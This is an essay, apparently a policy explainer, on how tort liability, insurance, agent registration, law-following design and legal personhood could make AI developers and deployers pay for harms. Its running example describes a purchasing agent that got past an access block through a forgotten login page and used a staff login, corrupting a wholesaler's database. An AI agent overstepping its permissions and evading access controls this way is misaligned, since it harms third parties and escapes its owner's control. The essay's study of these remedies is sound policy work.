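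Suppose a frontier developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If a precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve the probability of harm, it would reduce the expected loss by $250 million a year. The developer should take the precaution, and would be negligent if it did not.

But suppose the developer can pay only $50 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its own expected loss is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, and the precaution would reduce that to $25 million. The developer has no financial reason to spend $200 million to save $25 million, so it declines. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The developer would need assets of at least $400 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

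That calculation assumes strict liability. A negligence rule gives this developer a slightly stronger incentive to take the precaution, because a careful company owes nothing. The precaution would eliminate its expected liability of $50 million, but that is still only a quarter of what the precaution costs.

A negligence claimant has to identify the precaution that the developer should have taken, which is difficult for an outsider. Strict liability removes that burden. It also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of, and to consider whether the activity is worth its risks at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability.

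American courts normally reserve this form of strict liability for uncommon activities. Very few companies train frontier models, but millions of people use AI, so the rule would suit the developer better than a furniture maker that uses AI. It would require the developer to pay for its failures, but the developer could still release a model whose benefits exceed that cost. SC Media published an argument for negligence instead, on the ground that nobody can make a model impossible to misuse and a rule demanding perfection would stop every release, but strict liability does not demand perfection. Blycha and colleagues object more persuasively that companies will avoid using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure against the liability.

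### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, because nobody can collect $500 billion from a bankrupt company afterward. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the larger harm the developer risked.

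In the example, the developer's assets cover $50 million of the $500 million expected loss, and the public bears the other $450 million. If the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident, a punitive award of $4.5 billion for each small accident would add $450 million to the developer's expected yearly costs. If the $200 million precaution halves the chance of both kinds of accident, it would then save the developer $250 million, so the developer would take it.

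The award would be hard to defend on appeal. The US Supreme Court held in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the small accident did $20 million of damage, this award would be 225 times the compensation. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that suitable warning accidents may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the larger risk inconsistently, and that developers might spend on lawyers instead of safety.

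Developers could also prevent the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. If the precaution halved only the small accidents, the developer would still spend $200 million to save $225 million in punitive damages, but the risk of catastrophe would stay the same. Weil acknowledges this problem and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk.

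That condition would probably protect the furniture maker, because a list of approved suppliers would have kept the agent off the wholesaler's site without making the underlying model safer. The developer is in a worse position, because training the model to stop at access controls might have prevented both this break-in and a far more serious one. A court would have little evidence to estimate the risk of the second, though.

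### Compulsory insurance and pooled cover

Insurance would do more for the wholesaler. Most countries require drivers to carry liability insurance because a driver can easily do more damage than they can pay for, and so can a small firm with an agent. A $2 million policy would cover the wholesaler's loss. An insurer might also refuse to cover an agent with unlimited web access, or charge more for it. SC Media's commentary points out that insurers spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, by making it a condition of cyber insurance.

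Weil wants the required insurance cover to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. That would place the duty to insure mainly on developers, so a separate rule would have to apply to firms like the furniture maker.

The main objection is that insurers may not sell the policies. If insurance is compulsory and nobody sells it, the requirement amounts to a ban. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, aircraft makers, day-care providers and municipalities unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Insurers lack a long record of AI accidents on which to base prices, and they could not provide the $400 billion of cover that would make the precaution in the example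 worthwhile. No private company can insure against human extinction either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that this matters less if the measures that prevent insurable disasters also make extinction less likely.

The nuclear industry pools the risk of accidents. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a common fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the Act limits the industry's liability to that amount. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage itself. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

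A pool also does little to make any one member more careful. If ten AI developers each promised $50 billion, victims could recover the full $500 billion, but the developer that caused the accident would still lose only its own $50 billion, so it would still decline the precaution unless its contribution depended on its risk. According to Trout, the government's indemnity fee for nuclear plants was a fixed multiple of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce it by running the plant more safely.

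Trout proposes compulsory government insurance, with developers paying a risk-based fee for each large training run. If the annual fee in the example equalled the full expected loss, taking the precaution would cut the fee from $500 million to $250 million, so the developer would take it. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict how the others would answer, and would earn a bonus for answers that turned out more common than the group had predicted. People tend to expect others to share their honest views, so honest answers should earn more on average. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, but the government could leave out a company's own estimate when setting its fee.

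The main weakness is that nobody can check a 0.1% estimate of something that has never happened, and experts can all be wrong together. Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing and that a government could not compensate anyone after an existential disaster. For smaller harms, a fund has the advantage that victims do not always have to prove who was at fault. Hilbert notes that about 60% of the awards from America's vaccine injury fund come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the wholesaler even if investigators never worked out which agent had corrupted its database.

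### Registering models and agents

The wholesaler may not know whom to claim from, because its server logs may contain only the internet address of a large cloud company. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI needs a public record of who is responsible for what, as most markets already have. A company has to register an address where someone can deliver legal papers, and she would similarly require each agent to have a registration that links it to an accountable person or business.

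Hadfield also proposes a separate register for frontier models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how it trained and tested a model and what it knows about the risks. Registration would be less demanding than a licence because the developer would not have to pass any test. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone who is not allowed to work. The government could then stop most commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. After the sudden shutdown of Fable 5, customers would reasonably want notice and a way to appeal.

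With registration, the wholesaler in the timber case could look up the agent and send its claim to the furniture maker or the furniture maker's insurer. The wholesaler's website could also refuse agents without a valid registration. Weinstock calls this second idea a dog collar, and suggests that a shop might also let some agents browse but not buy. The objection is that the agents most likely to cause trouble are the least likely to identify themselves. The purchasing agent had already evaded one control, and a forgotten login page would not have checked its registration. Car number plates have the same weakness but are still useful, because most drivers who cause accidents are not criminals. Registration would also reduce owners' privacy if every website could see who sent an agent. To limit this, a register could reveal the owner's name only to a court or regulator, or to someone who shows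 evidence of damage.

Blycha and colleagues would go further and attach machine-readable legal terms to each registered agent. Software would check those terms before the agent acts. Such a check might have stopped the agent at the login page. They list participants outside the system as one of its limits, and they have not yet tested it in practice.

### Agents designed to obey the law

Another approach is to build the restraint into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when their users want them to. It calls an agent that is loyal to its user but ignores the law an "AI henchman". Earlier proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but current language models can read statutes directly. A law-following purchasing agent would have stopped at the block and told the owner that it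 could not get a price from this wholesaler.

O'Keefe and colleagues would also have the law impose duties directly on agents, without necessarily giving them a person's rights. That could help the wholesaler, because a court could hold the furniture maker responsible if the agent broke a rule that would bind a human employee. Nobody would have to prove that the owner intended a break-in. Judges would still have to decide what it means for software to "know" or "intend" something, since many legal duties depend on a person's state of mind.

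A more practical difficulty is that the law is often unclear. Using someone else's staff login is plainly wrong, but courts have disagreed about whether it is illegal to collect public data from a website whose owner objects. An agent that refuses whenever the law is unclear will be useless for much ordinary work, but otherwise it will sometimes break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce the problem by concentrating on high-stakes uses, such as government, and on core areas such as criminal and constitutional law. Developers also cannot yet guarantee that a model will always follow an instruction, including an instruction to obey the law. Designing agents to follow the law would make accidents rarer, but the wholesaler would still need someone to pay when an agent still caused harm.

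### Legal personhood

Some writers would make the agent itself liable by giving it legal personhood, the status that lets companies own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Weinstock suggests that this could help bring ownerless agents under the law, though he prefers the word "incorporation" because people get nervous about "personhood" for AI. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets will eventually need legal personhood for agents, since tracing every transaction back to a human is expensive. She adds that an agent would have to hold assets or insurance to meet claims against it.

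The main objection to legal personhood for AI agents is that it would protect the people behind them. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that corporate personhood can shield individuals from liability, and instead proposes using an agent's behaviour as evidence of the human choices behind it. In the timber case, the furniture maker and the developer could both say that the wholesaler should sue the agent, whose only asset might be a $5,000 purchasing budget. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions failed partly because no law supported it, and a personhood statute might provide that support.

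Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. Companies are therefore not evidence that legal personhood works without people. An AI agent can act without any such officeholder, so giving it legal status would not provide anyone to question.

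Legislators could answer the charge by keeping the developer and deployer liable alongside the agent and requiring enough insurance. The wholesaler would then get its $2 million, but it would get the same amount if the law required the furniture maker to insure its agent. Personhood would help mainly when no human or company is left to sue, and an agent in that position is unlikely to register or buy insurance. An industry-funded insurance pool, which Weinstock also proposes, could compensate the agent's victims without anyone having to sue it.
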